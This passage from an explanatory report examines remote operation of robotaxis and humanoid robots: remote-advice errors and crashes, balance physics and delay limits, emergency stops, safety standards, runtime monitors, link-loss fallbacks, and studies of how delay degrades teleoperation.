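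The agency has not yet determined the cause, and in September 2026 it still marked its account as preliminary. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, expected the full report to take 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

Waymo's software has also misjudged school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December 2025, when Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The operator's wrong answer came a month after that recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further illegal pass on 25 March. Because the software makes such mistakes, a second opinion could be valuable. We do not know how often an operator's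 correct answer has kept a car waiting behind a bus, because such cases do not lead to investigations.

The companies' main reply to the objection is that the vehicle always makes the final decision. Zoox's letter to Markey says that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the operator had seen an outdated picture. Waymo says it tests in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. It also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which found that its remote work followed the industry's best practice and counted as assistance, not driving. But the Austin operator gave the car a false fact rather than an unsafe path, and testing whether cars refuse unsafe paths would not necessarily reveal that weakness. A car could wait if one person answers "yes" but ask a second person before acting on a "no".

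### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote operators have had collisions while driving the cars themselves. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) identified three in Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward, then accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, in Houston, a third was trying to get a car out of a dead-end road when the car entered a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

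Electrek later raised the count to five, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. In August an operator in Dallas hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while passing between it and a concrete mixer. Another operator, in Austin, hit a rubbish container in an alley at about 1 mph. By then Tesla had filed 36 reports of robotaxi incidents of all kinds.

The Tesla crash reports do not show that remote driving is more dangerous than advice would have been in the same places. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover collisions. Tesla does not publish how often its operators drive, so the five collisions might be a large share of these manoeuvres or a tiny one. Operators also take over where the software has already failed, in places that would be awkward for any driver.

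They do show that a person can misjudge simple surroundings even at walking pace, when a fraction of a second of delay matters little. Limited vision seems a likelier cause than delay in several of these cases, though the reports do not confirm this. The speed limit probably did more for safety than the operators' skill. At 9 mph a car has about a fifteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 35 mph, and the January collision only scraped the front-left wing and tyre, according to the filing reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

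The same filing fits poorly with Tesla's description of direct control as a last resort. A safety monitor in the car had asked for help with navigation, and the operator took over once the car had stopped. The filing mentions no attempt to solve the problem with advice first. Markey had also asked every company about crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter, although two of the five collisions had already happened. They became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped withholding the descriptions in its crash reports.

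### Proposed laws since March 2026

When Markey published his findings, he asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 31 March 2026). He also promised a bill that would set standards for operators' location, latency and qualifications, and require companies to report on their work. The reporting requirement would do the most to answer the questions the letters left open, if it covered successful interventions as well as crashes.

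The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bill that would set requirements for remote assistants, local technicians who deal with incidents, and manual override systems, backed by civil penalties. The committee scheduled the bill for a hearing on 21 April.

In July Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a federal bill to stop driverless vehicles from impeding emergency services. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that it would set national standards for how these vehicles behave around emergency crews. Remote advice has a weakness here, because a car that stops and waits for an answer may be safe for its passengers while blocking a fire engine.

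### What a robot needs before advice can help

Remote advice works for robotaxis partly because the cars can already drive. An operator tells the car which side of an obstacle to take, and the car drives itself there. Many humanoids lack equivalent skills for work in a home. If a robot cannot fold a shirt, telling it to fold the sleeves first does not help much, and a person still needs to control it directly.

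Waymo's arrangement also depends on the car detecting when it needs help. In April 2026 one of its cars drove into floodwater in Texas, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If the software mistakes deep water for a wet road, nothing prompts it to request help, and an operator who is not watching will not intervene. Similarly, the humanoid with the frying pan keeps walking because its policy has not detected the slip.

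Even a robot that asked for advice would have to keep the situation from getting worse for several seconds. A car can often do this by braking, but a humanoid that stops walking still has to balance, and the pan may keep turning in its fingers. It would have to tighten its grip or put the pan down without advice before a remote person could usefully tell it what to do next.

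## The view that safety must rest on the robot itself

A remote adviser relies on the robot to stay safe while the adviser thinks, and even an operator in direct control relies on the robot's own balance loop. People who hold the third view conclude that a robot should be able to avoid causing harm without any human command. Aurora already requires this of its trucks. The main reason to require it of a humanoid is that a two-legged machine falls over quickly.

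### How quickly a humanoid falls

The simplest model of a standing humanoid is an inverted pendulum. It puts all the robot's mass at one point, at height h, on a stiff leg that pivots at the ankle. If the leg leans by a small angle θ, gravity accelerates the lean:

θ̈ = θ/T², with T = √(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For h = 0.9 m, about hip height on an adult-sized robot, the time constant T is 0.30 seconds. If the robot starts at rest with a lean of θ₀, its lean after t seconds is θ₀ cosh(t/T). The lean soon grows in proportion to exp(t/T), doubling every 0.21 seconds.

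Suppose the robot is leaning forward by 3 degrees. After 0.43 seconds without correction, it leans by 6.5 degrees. If its toes reach 10 cm beyond its ankles, its centre of mass is now in front of its toes, so it has to step or fall. If it still makes no correction, it hits the floor about 1.3 seconds after the start.

A controller can prevent this by measuring the lean and pushing back, but the measurement is always a little old. Let τ be the total delay from measurement to correction, and let the controller respond to both the angle and its rate of change:

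θ̈(t) = aθ(t) − pθ(t − τ) − dθ̇(t − τ), with a = g/h

The gains p and d set the strength of the two corrections. If p is smaller than a, the correction is too weak to overcome gravity. If p is too large, the late correction overshoots and the robot sways further each time. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the boundary where steady swaying begins as p = (a + ω²) cos(ωτ), where ω is the frequency of the sway. For slow swaying this is approximately a + ω²(1 − aτ²/2). It leaves room for a value of p above a only if aτ² is less than 2, so the delay must satisfy

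τ < √(2h/g)

For the 0.9 m robot the limit is 0.43 seconds, which is also how long a dropped object takes to fall 0.9 m. The minimum total delay for an operator using fast recent equipment was 0.36 to 0.64 seconds, so most of that range is over the limit. Shorter robots have even lower limits, and a miniature humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.3 m would have a limit of 0.25 seconds. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a delay of 0.22 seconds between the movement of the operator's hand and the robot's, excluding video delay and human reaction time.

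### Evidence from balancing sticks

Kovacs and colleagues asked 27 novices to balance a virtual stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse. The equipment had a delay of 122 ms, and the researchers added up to 300 ms more. To succeed, a participant had to keep the stick within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. The theory predicts that the shortest stick a person can balance grows with the square of the total delay, and this relationship fitted the results well for 21 of the 27 participants.

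Every participant needed a longer stick than the formula requires, because people cannot set the strength of their corrections exactly. By the paper's calculation, allowing for a 10% error in p makes the shortest possible stick about 2.4 times as long. The same allowance cuts the permissible delay for a robot of fixed height from 0.43 to about 0.28 seconds. The participants took 0.23 to 0.27 seconds to react, depending on the test, which would leave almost no time for cameras, networks and motors.

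With practice, people can balance shorter sticks than the simple formula allows. Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, trained students to balance real sticks on a fingertip and studied the six best. Their delay was about 0.23 seconds, for which the formula gives a minimum stick length of 39 cm, but two of them balanced a 32 cm stick for four minutes. Experts probably predict where the stick will be when their correction takes effect, using a feel for its motion acquired over 10 to 85 days of practice.

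The 0.43-second limit is therefore not absolute, but a prediction soon goes wrong if nothing updates it. Milton and colleagues also blocked the view of three of their experts as they balanced a 91 cm stick, and two of the three could not recover when the interruption lasted longer than half a second. An operator trying to balance a robot through a headset would face the same problem whenever the video froze.

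Delay also amplifies measurement errors, and prediction cannot remove this effect. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that a delay of τ amplifies these errors by a factor of at least exp(τ/T) at some frequency, whatever the design of the controller. For the 0.9 m robot, a loop with a delay of 20 ms amplifies them by at least 7%. With an operator in the loop, the factor is at least 3.3 for a delay of 0.36 seconds and 8.3 for 0.64 seconds. An error of half a degree in judging the robot's lean could become a sway of several degrees.

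The same model seems to fit both a fingertip and an ankle. *Response to perturbation during quiet standing resembles delayed state feedback* reports that people pushed while standing recover much as delayed correction of position and velocity would predict.

An operator can still do fast work with the robot's arms while the robot balances itself. In tests of *HuMiT*, a humanoid that copied its operator's movements caught a thrown ball in 2 of 10 attempts, while two slower systems caught none. *ExtremControl* reports that an operator could juggle ping-pong balls through its system. An operator may also prevent a fall by noticing a hazard, such as a wet floor, and stopping the robot before it gets there. But if the balance controller fails, a remote operator can do almost nothing before the robot hits the ground.

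### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

The usual remedy for a machine out of control is an emergency stop. *Stop Categories*, from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises the three kinds of stop in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The last column of the table below applies them to a two-legged robot.

| Category | What the machine does | Effect on a fixed arm | Effect on a walking humanoid |
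|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Brakes hold the joints | Legs give way and it falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Comes to rest, then brakes hold it | Must sit or kneel before the power goes off |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Holds its position | Stands still and keeps balancing |

According to the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category*, designers may use categories 0 and 1 to shut a machine down when there is danger, but not category 2. This makes sense for an arm, because a faulty machine that still has power might move again, but it rules out the only category that keeps a biped standing.

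The *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the manual for Kangaroo, a two-legged robot, warns that the emergency stop cuts power to every motor, so the legs go limp and the robot collapses. It tells users to keep clear and to attach the robot to a safety crane before they press the button. A family can't keep a robot on a crane in the kitchen the way a laboratory can during an experiment.

A stop sent from a distance can also make the robot fall on someone the operator can't see. Someone standing next to the robot can see who is in the way, while an operator looking through the cameras in its head may not know that a child is behind it. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, written for a legged robot, advise pressing the button immediately if a collision is likely, but warn that repeated needless use adds risk because the robot loses its controlled stability.

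Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* lets a remote program either cut the motors of Spot, the company's four-legged robot, immediately or make the robot stop and sit down first. The company's *Robot Services* recommends the second option where possible, because a sudden loss of power makes the robot drop. Sitting down first amounts to a category 1 stop. It works well for a low robot with four legs, but a humanoid has to lower itself much further, and the fault that prompted the stop may be in the legs it needs to do so.

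### The standard for robots that can fall over

Existing safety standards were not written for this problem. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. A third standard covers service robots but not industrial workplaces.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes robots with any number of legs and robots that balance on wheels.

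ISO approved the project in May 2025, and the more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part hope to publish the standard in about May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave this timetable in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). A working draft existed by 21 June 2025, the date in *ISO/WD 25785-1* from the Serbian standards institute, ISS. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue listed a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that consultation on it had begun. A parallel European project started on 9 January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1* from the German standards body, DIN.

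Even once published, the standard will not cover the humanoid with the frying pan, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as the one for service robots. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that an operator always steers would therefore not be covered, although it could injure someone just as badly if it fell on them. One that normally runs its own policy and accepts an occasional takeover presumably would be.

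### Makers' answers

For now, makers have to find their own solutions. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes several that companies presented at a trade fair in Chicago. Makers there said they knew of nobody seriously injured or killed by a humanoid, but some of their machines now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg). An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 700 joules when it falls. A 30 kg robot such as NEO would release about 265 joules from the same height.

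The German company Neura Robotics makes an 80 kg humanoid called 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, said that if a knee stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If that fails, it folds up and collapses in on itself like a demolished building, so that it doesn't topple onto a bystander. The aim is sensible, but Reger was describing his own product, and the report of his remarks includes no test results. Folding up under control also requires working motors and a working computer, so it may not help if the battery fails.

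A robot can avoid falling by kneeling before it loses power, because a kneeling robot, like KAIST's in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, does not have far to drop. It could kneel when it detects a minor fault, before the fault becomes serious, but every false alarm would interrupt its work.

Other companies avoid legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low, but the robot cannot climb stairs. One of Dexmate's founders told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". That may be too confident for a machine with long arms that lifts things off high racks, but cutting its power is much safer than cutting a biped's.

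Another approach is to give the safety system its own computing. Nvidia has announced a system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who works on robotics at Nvidia, said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to communicate often, and that Nvidia's software runs the two together. This communication lets the safety system distinguish a person reaching for a cup from one about to walk into the robot's arm. But sharing more hardware and software makes it more likely that one fault will disable both.

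### A simple controller that displaces the policy

Engineers call a more general version of this idea runtime assurance. The policy controls the robot while a separate program, the monitor, checks measurements such as speed, lean and distance from people. If one of them crosses its limit, a switch disconnects the policy and a much simpler controller brings the robot to a safe state. Nobody can check every action that a large neural network might choose, but runtime assurance lets engineers concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

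The limit has to leave enough time for the simple controller to succeed. For the standing robot, let x be the horizontal distance of its centre of mass in front of the ankle, and v the speed at which this distance is growing. The pendulum equation becomes ẍ = x/T², and the combination

ξ = x + vT

then grows at the rate ξ/T. The ankles can still save the robot as long as ξ has not passed the toes. If the monitor and the simple controller together take Δ seconds to act, the monitor must trigger before ξ reaches the distance to the toes multiplied by exp(−Δ/T).

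With toes 10 cm in front of the ankle, an onboard system that acts in 20 ms can wait until ξ reaches 9.4 cm. If an operator had to correct the lean, the alarm would have to sound at 3 cm for a total delay of 0.36 seconds, and at 1.2 cm for 0.64 seconds. The robot would probably exceed those limits whenever it leaned forward to pick something up. These figures assume that the robot does not step and that nothing slows the lean during the delay, so a real system would have somewhat more room, but an operator would still react more slowly than the onboard system.

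Runtime assurance is harder for a humanoid than for a car, because the simple controller has to balance the robot in whatever posture the policy has left it. *HuMiT* uses a single policy to balance the robot and copy the operator's movements. Overriding such a policy would also remove the robot's balance control, so its makers would need a second balance controller that is simple enough to verify but good enough to recover from a half-finished step with a pan in one hand. Makers could keep the existing balance layer and override only the slower policy above it, but they would then depend on a learned controller that they have tested but not fully verified.

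The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the camera fails to detect a child behind a sofa, a limit on distance will not protect the child. Fort Robotics, an American company, makes controllers that combine information from several sources, which can include cameras on the robot and in the workplace. The workplace cameras give the robot a second view of a factory floor, but few households would want to install them.

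### What a robot should do when the link fails

An operator's commands may stop arriving at any moment, so the robot must be able to detect when they do. One common method is a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's computer sends at regular intervals to show that it is still connected. Each heartbeat restarts an onboard timer, called a watchdog, which triggers a fallback if it runs out. *Handle disconnections safely*, from the remote-operation software company Formant, puts the data rate of the company's heartbeat at less than 0.004 megabits per second. Even the slow link in the DARPA Robotics Challenge could have carried that.

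Watchdogs can protect several layers of the robot. mjbots' *timeout mode 11* describes a watchdog inside a motor controller, which guards against a crash of the computer commanding the motor. After a timeout, the motor ignores new movement commands until it receives a stop command, so it cannot suddenly resume an old movement when the computer restarts. A remote link needs the same precaution, because an operator who reconnects after three seconds may be holding their arms differently.

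On Spot, the remote program also has to respond to a number that changes every time, so a frozen program that keeps sending its last message does not count as a live connection. But the protection depends on how long the timer runs. Boston Dynamics allows up to 65,530 seconds for the main connection, or more than 18 hours, and at that setting the watchdog would hardly protect anyone. Since version 3.3 of the software, users can also run the robot without this service.

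A very short timeout is also a problem because it causes false alarms. A timeout of 100 ms would have treated the android Yui's slowest round trip, 223 ms, as a lost link. But with a timeout of one second, a robot walking at 1 m/s could travel a metre before it reacted. False alarms matter less if the robot first responds mildly, such as by slowing down, and takes stronger measures only if it still receives no signal.

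Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets users set the steps a robot takes after losing contact. In its example, Spot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts to return by itself after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after a minute. These times might suit a robot inspecting an empty factory at night, but they are much too long for one holding something hot next to a person.

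When a humanoid in a home loses its link to the operator, the right fallback depends on what it is doing. It can stand still if its hands are empty and the floor is level. On a staircase, it should reach the next landing first. If it is helping someone out of a chair, it has to keep supporting them until they can sit down again, and if it is holding a frying pan, it needs to put the pan somewhere safe before it stops. Since the robot can't get instructions once the link has failed, it must always have a suitable fallback ready and change it as the task proceeds.

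A link failure is hardest to handle during a takeover. The operator has stepped in because the policy was making a mistake, so returning control to the policy may repeat the mistake, while shutting down may make the robot fall. The Tesla humanoid that collapsed after its operator apparently disconnected shows what can happen when a robot has no other good option. A robot needs a fallback that depends on neither the operator nor the policy and can at least set down what the robot is holding and keep it balanced.

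### Attackers can use the override channel too

An attacker who can send an override controls the robot, however well its makers trained the policy. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker nearby could use it to take full control of a robot, and the attack could spread from that robot to others within range. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had completed most of the fixes.

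Researchers have studied such attacks less than collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. Security and physical safety are hard to separate in a robot with a remote override, because an intruder can make it fall as easily as a broken joint can.

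Makers of industrial arms have begun to test for this. In February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that a Dobot arm met the cybersecurity requirements in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. The assessment included access control, proof of identity, secure communication and secure software updates (SGS, 2026). A humanoid with a remote operator needs these protections at least as much, because its override channel has to accept commands from outside the building.

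A heartbeat shows only that a program is answering, so the robot also has to check who is sending the commands. An attacker who cannot send commands may still be able to jam the link, which makes the watchdog time out. If the fallback is to cut the power, jamming is enough to make the robot fall. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback that remains safe when someone triggers it on purpose at the worst possible moment.

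Onboard limits, such as a cap on how fast the arm can move near a person's face, should apply whether the command comes from the policy, a tired operator or an intruder. This works only if nobody can switch the limits off through the remote channel. The limits will then sometimes block an honest operator's command that would have been right, such as a fast movement to pull someone out of danger.

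### A wrong task done smoothly

Critics reply that a robot can stay within every physical limit and still do harm. It might put a patient's evening pills into the morning compartment, or pour bleach into a bucket that already contains an acidic cleaner. Limits on force, speed and distance from people would not prevent either mistake.

Koetsier (2026) similarly argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decisions. The article draws on Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks robots should learn from every failure and unexpected event, and that humanoids are about ten years behind driverless cars in systems for collecting this experience. Cass has an interest in this conclusion because iMerit sells data services to companies that train AI, but the argument about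 collisions does not depend on the ten-year estimate. Collision avoidance is still necessary. Mint reports that a humanoid in China kicked a small child during a performance. A working distance limit might have prevented the injury, even without correcting the earlier mistake.

Makers could extend the monitor to check the meaning of the robot's actions as well as its motion. A second model could check for known dangers, such as bleach near other cleaners, and stop the robot. It would detect only the dangers it had been trained to recognise, and it might misread a scene for the same reasons as the policy. It would also need information about what the owner wanted. For example, throwing away a full bottle of pills is correct if the pills are out of date but a serious mistake if they are not.

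A remote operator can stop a mistake like this more easily than a fall. The robot may take half a minute to fetch the bleach, unscrew the cap and lift the bottle over the bucket, and an operator who understands the danger needs to send only one instruction to stop, which the robot can carry out while keeping its balance. But the mistake doesn't exceed any of the robot's limits, so it sets off no alarm, and the operator must already be watching to catch it.

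## How delay limits what an operator can do

When an operator tells a robot to stop, the only delay is the time the command takes to reach it. Correcting a movement takes longer because the operator has to see the result of each adjustment before judging the next one, so the delay recurs with every correction. A delay that would go unnoticed in a phone call can add many seconds to a task under manual remote control, or make it impossible.

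### Why late corrections overshoot

Suppose the frying pan has tilted in the robot's hand and the operator tries to level it. They turn their wrist, but the picture shows no change for a fraction of a second. If they keep turning until the pan looks level, it has already tilted too far the other way, and they have to turn back. Strong corrections make the pan swing from side to side, and above a certain strength each swing is larger than the last.

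In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues, who studied how pilots control aircraft, found a simple rule for where that limit lies. People adapt to the machine they are controlling. They anticipate more if it is sluggish and hold back if it is lively, until person and machine together reduce an error at a rate proportional to its size a moment earlier. This is the crossover model:

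de/dt = −ω_c e(t − τ)

Here e is the error and τ the total delay, including the operator's own reaction time. The crossover frequency ω_c measures how strongly the operator corrects. If the corrections arrive a quarter of a cycle late, the pan turns fastest just as it passes through level, and it keeps swinging for ever. This happens when ω_c τ = π/2, so the loop is stable only if

ω_c < π/(2τ)

With equipment that adds no delay, τ is about 0.25 seconds and the limit is 6.3 radians per second, or one full swing a second. If the camera, network and robot add 0.3 seconds, τ rises to 0.55 seconds and the limit falls to 2.9 radians per second. In McRuer's laboratory tasks, people corrected errors at roughly 3 to 5 radians per second. Someone who kept correcting at that rate would be stable with a delay of 0.25 seconds but unstable with 0.55, so an operator has to learn to correct more gently.

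Gentler corrections take longer. In this model, the strongest correction that never overshoots has ω_c = 0.37/τ, and a sudden error then takes about 4.6τ to shrink to a tenth of its size. That is 1.2 seconds when the total delay is 0.25 seconds and 2.5 seconds when it is 0.55 seconds, so the extra 0.3 seconds of delay in the equipment adds about 1.4 seconds to the correction.

The model applies to an operator who continuously corrects errors they cannot foresee. People do better with a familiar movement that they can plan as a whole. They do much worse if the machine falls over by itself, as an unbalanced humanoid does.

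### Aiming through a lag

Operators also have to aim at targets, such as the handle of the pan. Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, predicts how long this takes. In the law's modern form, the time increases with an index of difficulty, ID = log₂(D/W + 1), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width.

MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, extended the law to delayed feedback. Volunteers moved a cursor onto targets with a mouse while the computer delayed the cursor by up to 225 ms. At the longest delay their movements took 64% longer and they made about three times as many errors. The formula that fitted best, with all times in milliseconds, was

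T = 230 + (169 + 1.03 L) × ID

where L is the lag. For a handle 2 cm wide and 30 cm away, the index of difficulty is log₂ 16, or 4. The formula gives 0.91 seconds without lag and 1.73 seconds with a lag of 200 ms. For a target 10 cm wide at the same distance, the index is 2, and the same lag adds only 0.41 seconds. Lag multiplies the difficulty because a small target takes more corrections, and each one has to wait.

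Aiming a robot can take much longer than aiming a mouse. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, a team from the robot maker AgiBot asked operators to move a simulated robot's hand to random positions and orientations as quickly as possible, with ten trials for each condition. For a 2 cm target, the average time was about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 ms and 62 seconds with 800 ms. The time rose almost linearly with the delay, as though the operator had waited out the added delay about 60 times. Positioning the hand presumably takes many more corrections than putting a cursor on a square, because the operator must also match depth and angle.

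The same team found that delay slowed a simple pick-and-place task much less. Each extra 100 ms of delay in the gripper added about 200 ms to the task, because the gripper closes once and opens once. An operator can therefore have to wait out the delay twice or sixty times, depending on how often the task makes them check the result.

The operator also has to wait for the slowest part of the robot that the task needs. In AgiBot's experience this is usually the gripper, the waist or the base, so speeding up an arm that is already quick achieves little. AgiBot found that some smoothing filters took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made the robot lag by over 200 ms at certain speeds of movement.

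### Moving, waiting and looking

When delays are long, people stop trying to correct continuously. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), William Ferrell studied people using a remote manipulator with delays of roughly one to three seconds. They made a movement, waited for the picture to catch up and checked the result before moving again. This strategy prevents the growing swings described by the crossover model, because the operator sees where the remote hand has stopped before correcting its position.

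Operators may start to pause at much shorter delays than Ferrell's. *HuMiT* compared its own humanoid system, which has a median delay of 65 ms, with two others that had delays of 120 and 145 ms. With the slower systems, the robots stayed stable while carrying a water jug, pushing a wheeled chair, sitting down and hanging up a coat, but the operator had to pause and correct after each motion. *HuMiT* gives no completion times for this comparison, so we don't know how much time was lost.

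Moving and waiting works only if the situation stays the same during the wait. A cup on a table will still be there after two seconds, but a slipping pan or a person walking towards the robot will have moved.

### Ping-pong and cube stacking with the same robot

*ExtremControl* shows how much the effect of delay depends on the task. An operator steered a Unitree G1 with their own body movements. The researchers added delay by queuing these movements for 0, 2, 5 or 8 steps of 20 ms before passing them to the robot's policy, which gave total delays of about 50, 100, 150 and 200 ms. They ran ten trials of each task at each delay.

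| Delay from operator's movement to robot's | Ping-pong balls returned | Time a ball stayed balanced on the bat | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 ± 3.1 s | 7.6 ± 2.0 s |
| About 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 ± 1.7 s | 8.3 ± 2.7 s |
| About 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 ± 0.4 s | 9.5 ± 2.1 s |
| About 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 ± 0.6 s | 10.1 ± 3.8 s |

With ten trials, the drop from eight returned balls to two is unlikely to be chance, which would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The drop from 80% to 60% is a difference of only two balls, so it is weak evidence by itself. Balancing got no worse between 150 and 200 ms, perhaps because a ball takes about a second and a half to roll off the bat when corrections no longer help.

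Cube stacking slowed by 2.5 seconds, about 17 times the added delay. The times varied so much between trials that this difference could be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. But the average time rose with each increase in delay, as Fitts's law with lag predicts.

These results probably overstate how well a remote operator would perform. *ExtremControl* divides its delay into four stages: sensing the operator, sending the data, computing the command and moving the joints. None of these stages includes a camera or a video link, and the queue delayed only the commands. The operator therefore almost certainly watched the robot directly, although the paper does not say so. Adding a video system like Lv and colleagues', which takes 60 to 94 ms, would raise the total delay of the fastest version from 54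 ms to between 114 and 148 ms. That is close to the delay at which the operator returned only three balls in ten, and it does not include the time signals would take to travel to and from a distant robot.

### How slow other humanoid systems are

According to *ExtremControl*, all earlier humanoid systems have delays of over 150 ms. It estimated delays from video clips, using software that measured how fast the image moved around the operator's hand and around the robot's, then found the time shift that best aligned the two patterns. In a test on the researchers' own robot, this method gave 55 ms from one camera and 60 ms from another, while motion-capture equipment gave 51 ms.

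*HuMiT* used a similar method but ran two of the rival systems itself and filmed them at 200 frames per second. It found delays about half as long.

| System | Estimate in *ExtremControl* | Measurement in *HuMiT* |
|---|---|---|
| CLONE | 178 ms | – |
| OmniH2O | 185 ms | – |
| AMS | 201 ms | – |
| TWIST2 | 234 ms | 120 ms |
| HumanPlus | 340 ms | – |
| H2O | 373 ms | – |
| AMO | 380 ms | – |
| SONIC | 427 ms | 245 ms |
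| HOMIE | 454 ms | – |
| TWIST | Over 700 ms | – |
| *ExtremControl* | 54 ms | – |
| *HuMiT* | – | 65 ms |

*HuMiT* connected both rival systems to its own headset and trackers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, its figure of 120 ms for TWIST2 contradicts the claim that every earlier system took more than 150 ms. Understating the delays of competing systems would not have helped *HuMiT*, so its lower figures are more credible.

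*HuMiT*'s own 65 ms is a median from only 16 movements. The mean was 83 ms, because a few responses took much longer than the rest. The median was 60 ms for squats, 78 ms for punches and 85 ms for waves.

The ball-catching test is weak evidence for the value of this speed, because the difference between two catches in ten and none could easily be chance. The researchers also attribute *HuMiT*'s eight misses to the difference in reach between the operator's arms and the robot's, not to delay. In the four slower tasks, *HuMiT* succeeded in five to nine trials out of ten. The main causes of failure were a jug that tipped out of the grasp, a chair that was hard to steer, a seat out of view and a coat hanger at the wrong angle. At 65 ms, problems with grip and vision seem to matter more than delay.

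A fast response is also of little use if the robot can't copy the movement. *HuMiT* tested several controllers in simulation on its most dynamic set of movements. *ExtremControl*'s controller exceeded the permitted error in every clip, while *HuMiT*'s own stayed within it in 52.5%. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it is still a reason not to judge a system by its delay alone.

### Thresholds for driving and surgery

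Remote driving gets measurably worse at a round-trip delay of around 300 ms. The review *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026) reports that at about this delay, drivers swung the steering wheel more, left their lane more often and found the task harder. In one supporting experiment, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues' *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), 28 people drove several routes in a simulator.

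The crossover model suggests why trouble begins at a delay of around 300 ms. Adding 0.3 seconds to a reaction time of 0.25 seconds gives the total of 0.55 seconds worked out above, and at that total the limit is lower than the rate at which people usually make corrections.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found a similar range for a small mobile robot. Judging by its statistics, ten people apparently each drove at six levels of delay. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms, which the study treats as a critical threshold. That may be too strong, because errors rose progressively with delay and an experiment with ten people could easily miss a small loss at 100 ms.

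Longer delays have produced less consistent results. According to *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments*, delays above 700 ms may make remote operation nearly infeasible. Yet in another experiment people drove an unmanned ground vehicle with delays approaching 900 ms, although they overcorrected badly and took longer to finish. Speed probably explains much of the difference between such findings. A car at 35 mph travels 4.7 metres in 300 ms, while one at Tesla's remote-driving limit of 10 mph travels 1.3 metres.

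The limits for surgery that Varga and Haidegger quote match those in *Determination of the Latency Effects on Surgical Performance* (Xu, Perez and colleagues, 2014). Medical students practised cutting tissue and driving a needle on a simulator, with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms in steps of 100. The effect was mild up to 200 ms, and 300 ms was still suitable. Delays of 400 to 500 ms were tiring, those of 600 to 700 ms were acceptable only for simple, low-risk procedures, and from 800 ms surgery became very difficult. These limits apply better to planned steps than to emergencies, because a surgeon whose patient starts bleeding heavily can't slow down as much as the delay requires, as a student on a simulator can.

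### Steady delay and jitter

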